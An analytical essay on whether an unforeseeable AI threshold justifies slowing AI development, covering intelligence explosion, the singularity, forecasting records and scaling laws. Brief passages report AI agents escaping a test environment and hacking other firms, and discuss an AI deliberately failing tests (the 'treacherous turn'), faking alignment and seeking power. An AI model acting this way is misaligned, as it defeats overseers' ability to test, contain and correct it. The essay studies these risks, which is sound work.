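# Is an unforeseeable threshold a good reason to slow AI development?

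## Where the fear comes from and the terms needed to judge it

Some people believe that artificial intelligence (AI) is heading for a threshold, a point past which it would change human life profoundly. They argue that developers should slow down because nobody can foresee where that point lies, what crossing it would involve or what would come afterwards. The fear behind this argument is about seventy-five years old, and for most of that time only a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers held it.

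As of December 2026, people who build AI are raising this question themselves. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may surpass people.

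### From the intelligence explosion to the event horizon

Alan Turing voiced an early form of the fear in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Turing's prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a specific mechanism in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

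Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

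Being able to design a better machine does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements might shrink from one round to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stated the missing premise in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that supports his work. In the strong version of the idea, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement makes *k* others possible, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 and the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.1, the total grows until the machines meet some physical limit.

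*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not asking anyone to slow down. He did admit that he could not see far past the first such machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that the inability to foresee what comes next would extend beyond machine design to human affairs in general. He reasoned that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run trials in their heads instead of in the world. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap as wide as the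 one between people and other animals. Vinge called this event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Stan Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge supported the claim that nobody can see past this point with analogies and one piece of testimony. He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that the wall was getting closer. This is thin evidence, because a novelist needs to know enough about a future world to set a plot in it, while a government might only need to know whether people would still be in charge.

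Vinge also thought that parts of the event could be predicted. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected symptoms on the way, such as the automation of higher and higher level jobs. He also described how it might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, computers could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off before any machine "woke up". But he expected the trigger to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He could compare the month or two afterwards only to the rise of humankind.

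Vinge thought slowing down could not work, so he did not recommend it. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that anyone who outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He did think people had some freedom to set the starting conditions. Amodei gives this freedom much more weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. The argument for slowing needs something like Amodei's view, because if nothing people do in the extra time can change the risk, slowing down only postpones it.

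Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gave Vinge's idea its current name. The essay sorts talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The strong claim of Accelerating Change is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Intelligence Explosion is Good's feedback loop. Event Horizon, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, has the core claim that minds better than human ones will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky complains that people mix the schools together even though their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends past smarter-than-human AI to describe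 the year 2099 is denying the strong Event Horizon claim.

The reasoning behind the strong claim comes from chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next, a person would have to play at its level. By the same logic, anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would already be one. But a beginner who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it will win. In *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 entry in the AI Alignment Forum wiki, steven0461 argues more generally that people who can predict a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they cannot say how. The strong claim is therefore strongest when nobody knows the machine's goals, which is also the case that worries people most.

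Even in that case, the thesis is only about what follows superintelligence. It gives no reason to think people could not see superintelligence coming, so anyone who says the threshold's *location* is unforeseeable needs a separate argument.

### Transformative AI, recursive self-improvement and deep uncertainty

**Transformative AI** is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be AI that did most of the work in offices, factories and laboratories at lower cost than people. This definition is looser than Good's because it depends only on effects, and a system could transform society without surpassing every person at every intellectual task.

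**Recursive self-improvement** means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones. For example, a model might write part of the software that trains its successor, which might then do the same, better, for the next model. Some writers reserve the term for the end point of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says its own work has not reached that point, though its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. In the broad sense it is a matter of degree, while in Anthropic's sense it has not happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026)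 that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight".

**Deep uncertainty** is a state in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Roulette involves risk but not deep uncertainty, because the player knows the odds. A dispute from the summer of 2026 comes much closer to deep uncertainty. Altman told a podcast in July that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be hugely positive. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied, in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), that present systems cannot make themselves smarter, because training fixes a model's parameters and the model learns nothing while it runs. Their reply would not persuade someone who thinks in Anthropic's terms, since a model with fixed parameters can still help build its successor.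 The two sides disagree about which process to model, and until they settle that, neither has much reason to accept the other's probabilities.

### Three things that "threshold" can mean

In Vinge's account a machine suddenly becomes far more able, the old rules of human life go "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and events run "beyond any hope of control". He treats this as a single event. It is really three, and people who speak of a threshold in AI may have any one of them in mind:

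- A **capability jump** is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, well above the earlier trend.
- A **sudden change in society** is a large shift in how people work, govern or fight, too quick for institutions to adapt while it happens.
- A **point of no return** is the moment after which people can no longer reverse or correct a development, whether or not they notice it.

Suppose a country is considering letting AI run its electricity grid. A company trains a model that is far better at the job than anyone expected, tests it on a simulated grid and never deploys it. This is a capability jump, but nothing outside the laboratory has changed. Now suppose the model is mediocre and several years old, but a new law lets utilities use it. Within three months, every utility has installed it and thousands of control-room staff have lost their jobs. Society has changed suddenly without a jump in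 capability, and the utilities could still call their staff back. Finally, suppose the software improves a little each year for thirty years, and the utilities never replace the engineers who retire. Nobody ever sees a jump or an upheaval. But on a date no one records, the last person who could run the grid by hand is gone, and the country can no longer switch the software off.

The recent calls for caution concern more than one threshold. Altman worries mainly about society, which he thinks may need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also looks at society, and lists problems that rapid AI progress would bring within a short period, including new weapons, the rights of digital beings and a seizure of power by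 whoever controls superintelligence. The concern of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to the point of no return. He doubts that any company has solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Evidence about one kind of threshold can be useless for another. Years of smoothly rising test scores would be evidence against a coming jump in AI capability, but they wouldn't show whether a country still has engineers who can run its power grid.

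### Slowing, pausing and halting

**Slowing** means advancing at a lower rate. Amodei asks for this, and he expects that even then "Progress will still seem fast". **Pausing** means stopping for a set time. A single company can do this, as OpenAI did when it paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other firms. **Halting** means stopping until stated conditions are met. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

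Real proposals blur these distinctions. The best-known call for a pause, a March 2023 open letter, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for "at least" six months, and some readers took "at least" to support a stop of any length. OpenAI's November 2026 limits would work more like a series of possible halts, because developers would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

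### What a reader has to work through

To judge the argument, a reader has to write out its premises, identify which kind of ignorance they rely on, and check how well people have predicted AI progress so far. If the threshold does look hard to foresee, the reader also has to check whether gradual progress might still give enough warning. The reader then needs a rule for deciding when nobody can trust the probabilities, and a way to treat long-run effects that nobody can list. The reader must also weigh the downsides of delay against what people would learn or build in the extra time. Finally, the reader has to choose between slowing, pausing and halting, which depends on the kind of threshold, and consider rivals who may not slow down at all. These later steps matter because waiting might not make an unforeseeable threshold easier to foresee or safer to cross.

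## Write the argument out and find which kind of ignorance it relies on

Written out in full, the argument for slowing down runs like this:

1. AI development is heading for a threshold.
2. Nobody can foresee it.
3. Crossing it may be irreversible.
4. A bad crossing would be worse than a late one.
5. Extra time improves the odds of a good crossing.
6. So developers should slow down.

Someone who says "nobody can foresee this, so slow down" has skipped from the second line of the argument to the last. That doesn't follow, because the same ignorance can go with opposite advice. Suppose a patient needs an operation and no surgeon can say how it will turn out. If waiting a month would let the hospital scan her and find out where to cut, she should probably wait. If the surgeons know just as little but the month would bring only more pain, she should not.

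The argument also needs slowing down to raise the chance of a good crossing by enough to make up for the delay. Let *p* be the chance that a crossing at today's pace goes well, and *d* the amount by which slowing down would raise that chance. Let *G* be the value of a good crossing, *B* the value of a bad one, and *c* the value lost by arriving late. Full speed is then worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* on average, and slowing down is worth (*p* + *d*)*G* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*B* − *c*. The difference is *d*(*G* − *B*) − *c*, so slowing down is better only if *d* is greater than *c*/(*G* − *B*). If *c* is a hundredth of *G* − *B*, for example, slowing down has to raise the chance of a good crossing by more than one percentage point.

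The chance *p* has dropped out, so two people who disagree wildly about how likely disaster is can still agree on whether to slow down, provided they agree on how much the extra time would help. But *d* cannot exceed 1 − *p*, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand sees little to gain. The premises also leave a gap. Even if *c* is smaller than *G* − *B* (premise 4) and *d* is above zero (premise 5), the delay could do more harm than good, so the argument also needs the extra time to improve the odds enough to outweigh *c*. Irreversibility matters because *B* would be close to *G* if people could repair a bad crossing afterwards.

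Foresight mostly affects when to slow down. If developers knew the threshold was four years away, they could go at full speed for three years and then slow down. Since they do not know, anyone who wants to slow down before the threshold has to start early.

### What each kind of ignorance supports

"Nobody can foresee it" can mean that nobody knows where the threshold lies, that nobody knows what lies beyond it, or that nobody will be able to tell when AI has crossed it. Someone can easily be ignorant in one of these ways but not the others. A skater on a frozen lake knows what is under the ice but not where the ice is thin. An emigrant sailing in 1600 knew the day of departure but almost nothing about the destination. A family with a leaking stove may know what carbon monoxide does and still not notice they are breathing it.

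Not knowing *where the threshold lies* is a reason to start slowing before there is any sign of it, but it isn't a reason to expect harm. The skater is afraid because she knows cold water is dangerous. The threshold might also be decades away, in which case slowing early would mean giving up a great deal before it protected anyone.

Vinge's picture of an opaque wall involves ignorance of *what lies beyond* the threshold, which supports less than people tend to assume. It supports the claim that the crossing "may be irreversible", but only in the sense that, for all anyone knows, it may also be easy to undo. It counts against the premise that extra time helps, because people cannot prepare for something they know nothing about.

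Some apparent ignorance of this kind is a failure of imagination. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (Mudd, 2026) borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can picture. A person can know that a chain of events might kill millions and still not feel it as real. That would explain why people underreact to a known danger, which is different from the danger being unknowable.

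Not being able to tell *when AI has crossed* the threshold supports irreversibility most directly, since people can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. But it can also support conclusions that go too far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI might behave well, and even fail tests on purpose, until it was too strong to stop. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher draws out the implication that if a machine can hide its abilities that well, one that already exists may have crossed the threshold. Danaher's candidates are Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing Watson.

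Danaher thinks a reader can respond to this result in two ways. They can call it absurd, as people ignore David Hume's doubts about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and carry on with careful testing. Or they can shut down all AI research and hope that it is not too late. Neither response is to slow down. Slowing down helps only if the extra time gives people a chance to detect a danger, so the argument for it depends on detection being difficult but possible.

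### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The claim that nobody can see past the threshold rests largely on the premise that you must be as smart as a player to predict their moves. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that you can be less smart and still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky could only guess that each man would make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so his guesses for the two would be identical. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

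In his other example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. He does not need to know where in the city they started.

This sort of unpredictability differs from noise. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, compares Deep Blue with a program that moves at random. An onlooker who sees a bizarre move should expect the random program to lose sooner, but should suspect that the move is good if Deep Blue made it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer, "In some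 respects, but not in every respect."

### Is a superintelligence unpredictable in every respect?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess point about moves into a short proof by contradiction. The proof covers only the precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim. Yampolskiy says people might still do better than guessing at random, and he quotes writers on what they would expect to hold after superintelligence arrives. Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to follow some of the ordinary logic of economics, and Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics would still rule some futures out.

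Even the claim about moves has exceptions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for perfect play, so a careful ten-year-old can hold any superintelligence to a draw. Chaos also limits what a superintelligence can predict. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so no mind could predict the path much further.

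Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more ambitious argument in an essay on whether anyone can predict AI systems at all. They start from a result by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop) to show that no single procedure can check every possible AI for safety. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this result shows little by itself, because similar reasoning shows that no procedure can check whether every possible program works as a calculator, and engineers still build reliable calculators.

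Their own argument concerns one particular highly intelligent system. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether the system would act safely, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure exists. They concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, which people make about themselves all the time. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without deliberating, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

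So the claim of total unpredictability fails, but we can't work out whether people will survive a superintelligence from the fact that it will obey physics. Predictions about chess players are more useful because the rules fix what both players are trying to do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their best point here, which is that anyone who says what an AI's goals are is already predicting what it will do. They imagine developers who train a robot to find a red square in a maze. Once the robot is free and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it learned to like red floors. Its developers thought they knew its goal, but they were mistaken, so any forecast they based on that goal was wrong.

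### If nothing can be known, why expect harm?

If we can know nothing about what lies beyond the threshold, we have no more reason to expect harm than benefit, and a delay is as likely to postpone a cure for every disease as a catastrophe. Someone who does know something about it can argue for delay from that knowledge, but then the claim that the threshold is an impenetrable wall adds nothing to the argument.

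Total ignorance would also make it hard to decide how to act. Danaher draws a comparison with believers who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons no human can grasp. Critics object that if any suffering might serve a hidden good, a believer who found an injured child tied to a tree would have no idea whether to help. Someone who took the wall entirely seriously would be just as unable to decide what to do about AI, a condition close to what philosophers call cluelessness. They could still prefer the familiar to the unknown, but that is a rule for choosing and gives no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

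Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't hold consistently to either side. They say that the behaviour of smarter systems lies behind an "epistemic event horizon" and refuse to put a probability on catastrophe, but they also say that their argument gives reason to think catastrophe more likely. Their reason is that current safety work does little to change the odds, which is alarming only to someone who already thinks the odds are bad. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to build such a system. That may be a sensible rule, but nobody demands the same proof from calculator makers, and the difference comes from beliefs about what each machine could do.

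### The reply that most possible outcomes are bad

The best answer to the dilemma is an attempt to show that ignorance is itself a reason to expect harm. Human welfare depends on many particular conditions. If a very powerful process is not aimed at preserving those conditions, most of the outcomes it could produce will lack some of them. So the less anyone knows about where such a process is heading, the worse they should expect it to turn out for people.

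Yudkowsky gives the classic version in *Value is Fragile*, another essay on Read the Sequences. He writes that a future that does not inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all of those values but lacks the dislike of boredom, and so fills the universe with one highly optimised experience, repeated until the end of time. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes everyday cases that the 2025 book uses to support this kind of prediction. A lottery ticket buyer can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and an ice cube in hot water will melt even though nobody can track its molecules.

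Those cases work because people know how the process selects its outcomes. A fair lottery gives every combination the same chance, and physics explains why nearly all the arrangements the molecules can reach are lukewarm water. Nobody has an equally good account of how training selects an AI's goals, so it is unclear what "most" means when applied to them.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* applies Bertrand's paradox to the reply. A chord is drawn at random across a circle, and the question is how likely it is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Picking two random points on the circumference gives 1/3, picking the chord's midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and picking the midpoint at random anywhere in the circle gives 1/4.

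*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong, so counting alone would predict that the network fails on new sums. Instead, it learned a pattern that carried over to them. Networks that fit their training examples but fail on new ones do exist, and other researchers have found some close to the good ones by deliberately training for failure, but ordinary training avoids them.

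This is strong evidence against relying on counting alone, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Belrose and Pope mainly argue against a narrower fear, that training will produce AIs that fake good behaviour while they plan to seize power. A machine able to remake the world would also meet situations far stranger than a sum missing from its training data.

A commenter on the Bertrand essay objects that nearly every way of counting goals makes friendly ones rare, unless the person counting builds in a lot of specific information. The author replies that, of all the possible DNA that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would also give it legs, yet mice have legs because evolution selects for them. The question is then how hard it is to build a process that selects for machines that do not harm people, and the author thinks nobody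 really knows. The commenter's objection therefore looks fairly good for a process that nobody has aimed, but AI companies are trying to aim theirs, so the remaining disagreement is about how well they can do it.

The word "powerful" needs support too. An indifferent machine that didn't try to expand its influence would do little damage, so the reply usually relies on Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal will want resources and power as a means to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal case for this claim nor the mathematical theorems offered for it establish a version strong enough to show a serious existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes such criticism to show that the claim lacks support, not that it is false, and grants that there is not yet a satisfactory general formal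 argument for it.

Future systems might also fail to pursue any one thing for long. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias squared plus variance. On a multiple-choice test, a biased model keeps picking the same wrong answer, while a high-variance model picks different answers on different tries. Failures from bias look like a machine with the wrong goal, and failures from variance look more like industrial accidents. If accidents dominate in very capable systems, the chess analogy is weaker, because it relies on Kasparov steering steadily towards a win. Industrial accidents can kill a lot of people, but they do not suggest an opponent who is bound to win.

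Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about alien goals with an analogy to evolution rather than evidence. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says its thesis depends on three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Answering each one requires knowledge about particular machines and the people who build them.

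So the reply infers harm from partial knowledge of what training produces and what powerful agents do with it, not from ignorance. A person can have that knowledge and still not know where the threshold is. The argument for slowing is most plausible in this form: people know enough about what lies beyond the threshold to worry, but not enough about where it is to put off slowing down.

### The opposite mistake

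Some people start from the same ignorance and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) reported that in March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen urged readers to acknowledge "radical uncertainty" about a future with AI. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee what AI will bring, so "We should take the plunge."

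Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) names the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Few people would find the extreme uncertainty of that situation reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving "kill everyone" a one per cent chance would not help, because that figure depends on how finely the list is divided. Past cases do not settle whether AI will be safe either. None of a hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count each of about a dozen more intelligent successor species has wiped out the one before it.

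Alexander then says that under total uncertainty one should assign a probability of 50 per cent. Belrose and Pope's criticism applies here too, since "either it happens or it doesn't" would give every event an even chance. Cowen makes one good point, that destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society adapts. People who think at length about what lies beyond the threshold may become pessimistic for that reason alone.

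The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, doubts that the threshold is coming at all. In a recent video she argues that the doom scenario depends on machines building machines smarter than people. Nobody can say exactly what operations that would take, she says, because anyone who knew would have built such a machine already. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

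Her colleague Olle Häggström answered in November with *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026). He points out that her argument uses no fact about AI except that the technology does not exist yet, so it would justify dismissing concern about every future technology. It would also justify dismissing economists' growth forecasts, which depend mainly on inventions nobody has made. His main example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis, because nobody had built one.

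Häggström adds that ignoring a technology until it exists means learning by trial and error. This has worked well when others could learn from the failure, as with a plane crash, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

Hattiangadi's premise about knowing the operations is itself doubtful. Deep Blue's programmers did not know the moves that would beat Kasparov, though they did write its search procedure. Developers of a modern AI model instead write a training procedure, and training determines most of what the model does. People can therefore build a machine that outperforms them without being able to spell out how it does so.

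Häggström's answer shows that "nobody knows how" doesn't imply "nobody need worry". It does not show that machines will outsmart people by 2030, the date Hattiangadi was disputing, and one famous case of a sceptic proved wrong overnight is weak evidence of how often sceptics are wrong. For evidence on how likely machines are to outsmart people, Häggström refers readers to technical research on whether AI can automate its own development.

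## Check how well AI progress has been predicted

The second line of the argument for slowing is that nobody can foresee the threshold. Forecasters have been making dated, numerical predictions about AI for several years, so a reader can check part of that claim against results. They have mostly been right that AI would improve, but have done much worse at predicting when particular things would happen and how much would change at once.

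Fully foreseeing a transition requires knowing its date, size and consequences. Predicting only its direction ("chess computers will keep improving") is easier than predicting any of these, but doesn't help much in deciding when to slow down.

### What physicists could calculate about Trinity

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, is a useful contrast because some of the scientists had feared it might destroy the world, and they had a way to check. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion released enough heat to sustain itself, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gives the full argument. It compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that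 the hot air would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were greater at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

The question has the same form as Yudkowsky's question about whether each AI improvement triggers more than one other. The physicists could answer theirs because they knew which nuclei were in the air and could put an upper limit on the reaction rates they had not measured. Nobody can do the same for AI, because no theory predicts a trained model's abilities or goals from its training procedure. The outcome also depends on what companies, governments and users do with the model, and there is no known upper limit on that.

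The physicists did not foresee everything, though. Before the Trinity test they ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion, and the bets ranged from a complete dud to 45,000 tons of TNT. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, bet on 300 tons. The explosion was about 21,000 tons. Nine years later the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about 6 million tons and got 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. So a calculation can rule out danger only from the reactions that someone has thought to include. But before Trinity the physicists had a limit on the worst consequence, so Oppenheimer could be wrong about the size by a factor of 70 without endangering the planet.

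### Smooth loss curves and sudden skills

The closest thing AI has to a physical law is about **loss**, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the next word in a sentence is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 90 per cent, the loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. At 10 per cent, the loss would be about 2.3. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model has not seen.

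Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. Loss is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, so using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.89. These **scaling laws** are good enough to plan with. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

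A developer who knows a model's loss in advance still doesn't know what the model will be able to do, because loss is an average over every kind of text. A small drop might come from slightly better guesses at common words, or from learning arithmetic, which affects few words but matters much more. In one task in the same OpenAI report, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

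Researchers have had a well-known dispute about whether skills really appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models scored about as well as chance and larger ones did far better. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters began to manage it. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and said nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

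Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the models' scores improved gradually.

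This happens, for example, in a task that needs every step to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, a model goes from rarely completing a ten-step task to completing it more often than not. It still usually fails a thirty-step task at that point, and its success rate there climbs steeply only later. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that nothing strange happens inside the model. But an employer deciding whether to hand over a task, or a hacker deciding whether to try it, cares about success on the whole task. To predict the rise, a forecaster would need to know which steps the task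 contains, how reliable the next model will be at each, and how often it will catch its own mistakes.

Later work has made the gap between loss and skill look wider. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Developers also now do much of their work after pretraining, the stage that loss measures. One later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't measure this stage. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in skill. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

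Reinforcement learning may also explain why progress on several measures of capability sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fitted the past about equally well, so Epoch AI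 could not settle on a growth rate. Such curves can differ enormously a few years ahead, which makes it hard to predict when a threshold will be reached.

### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful test so far. It collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Some were experts in AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

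Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than both groups expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

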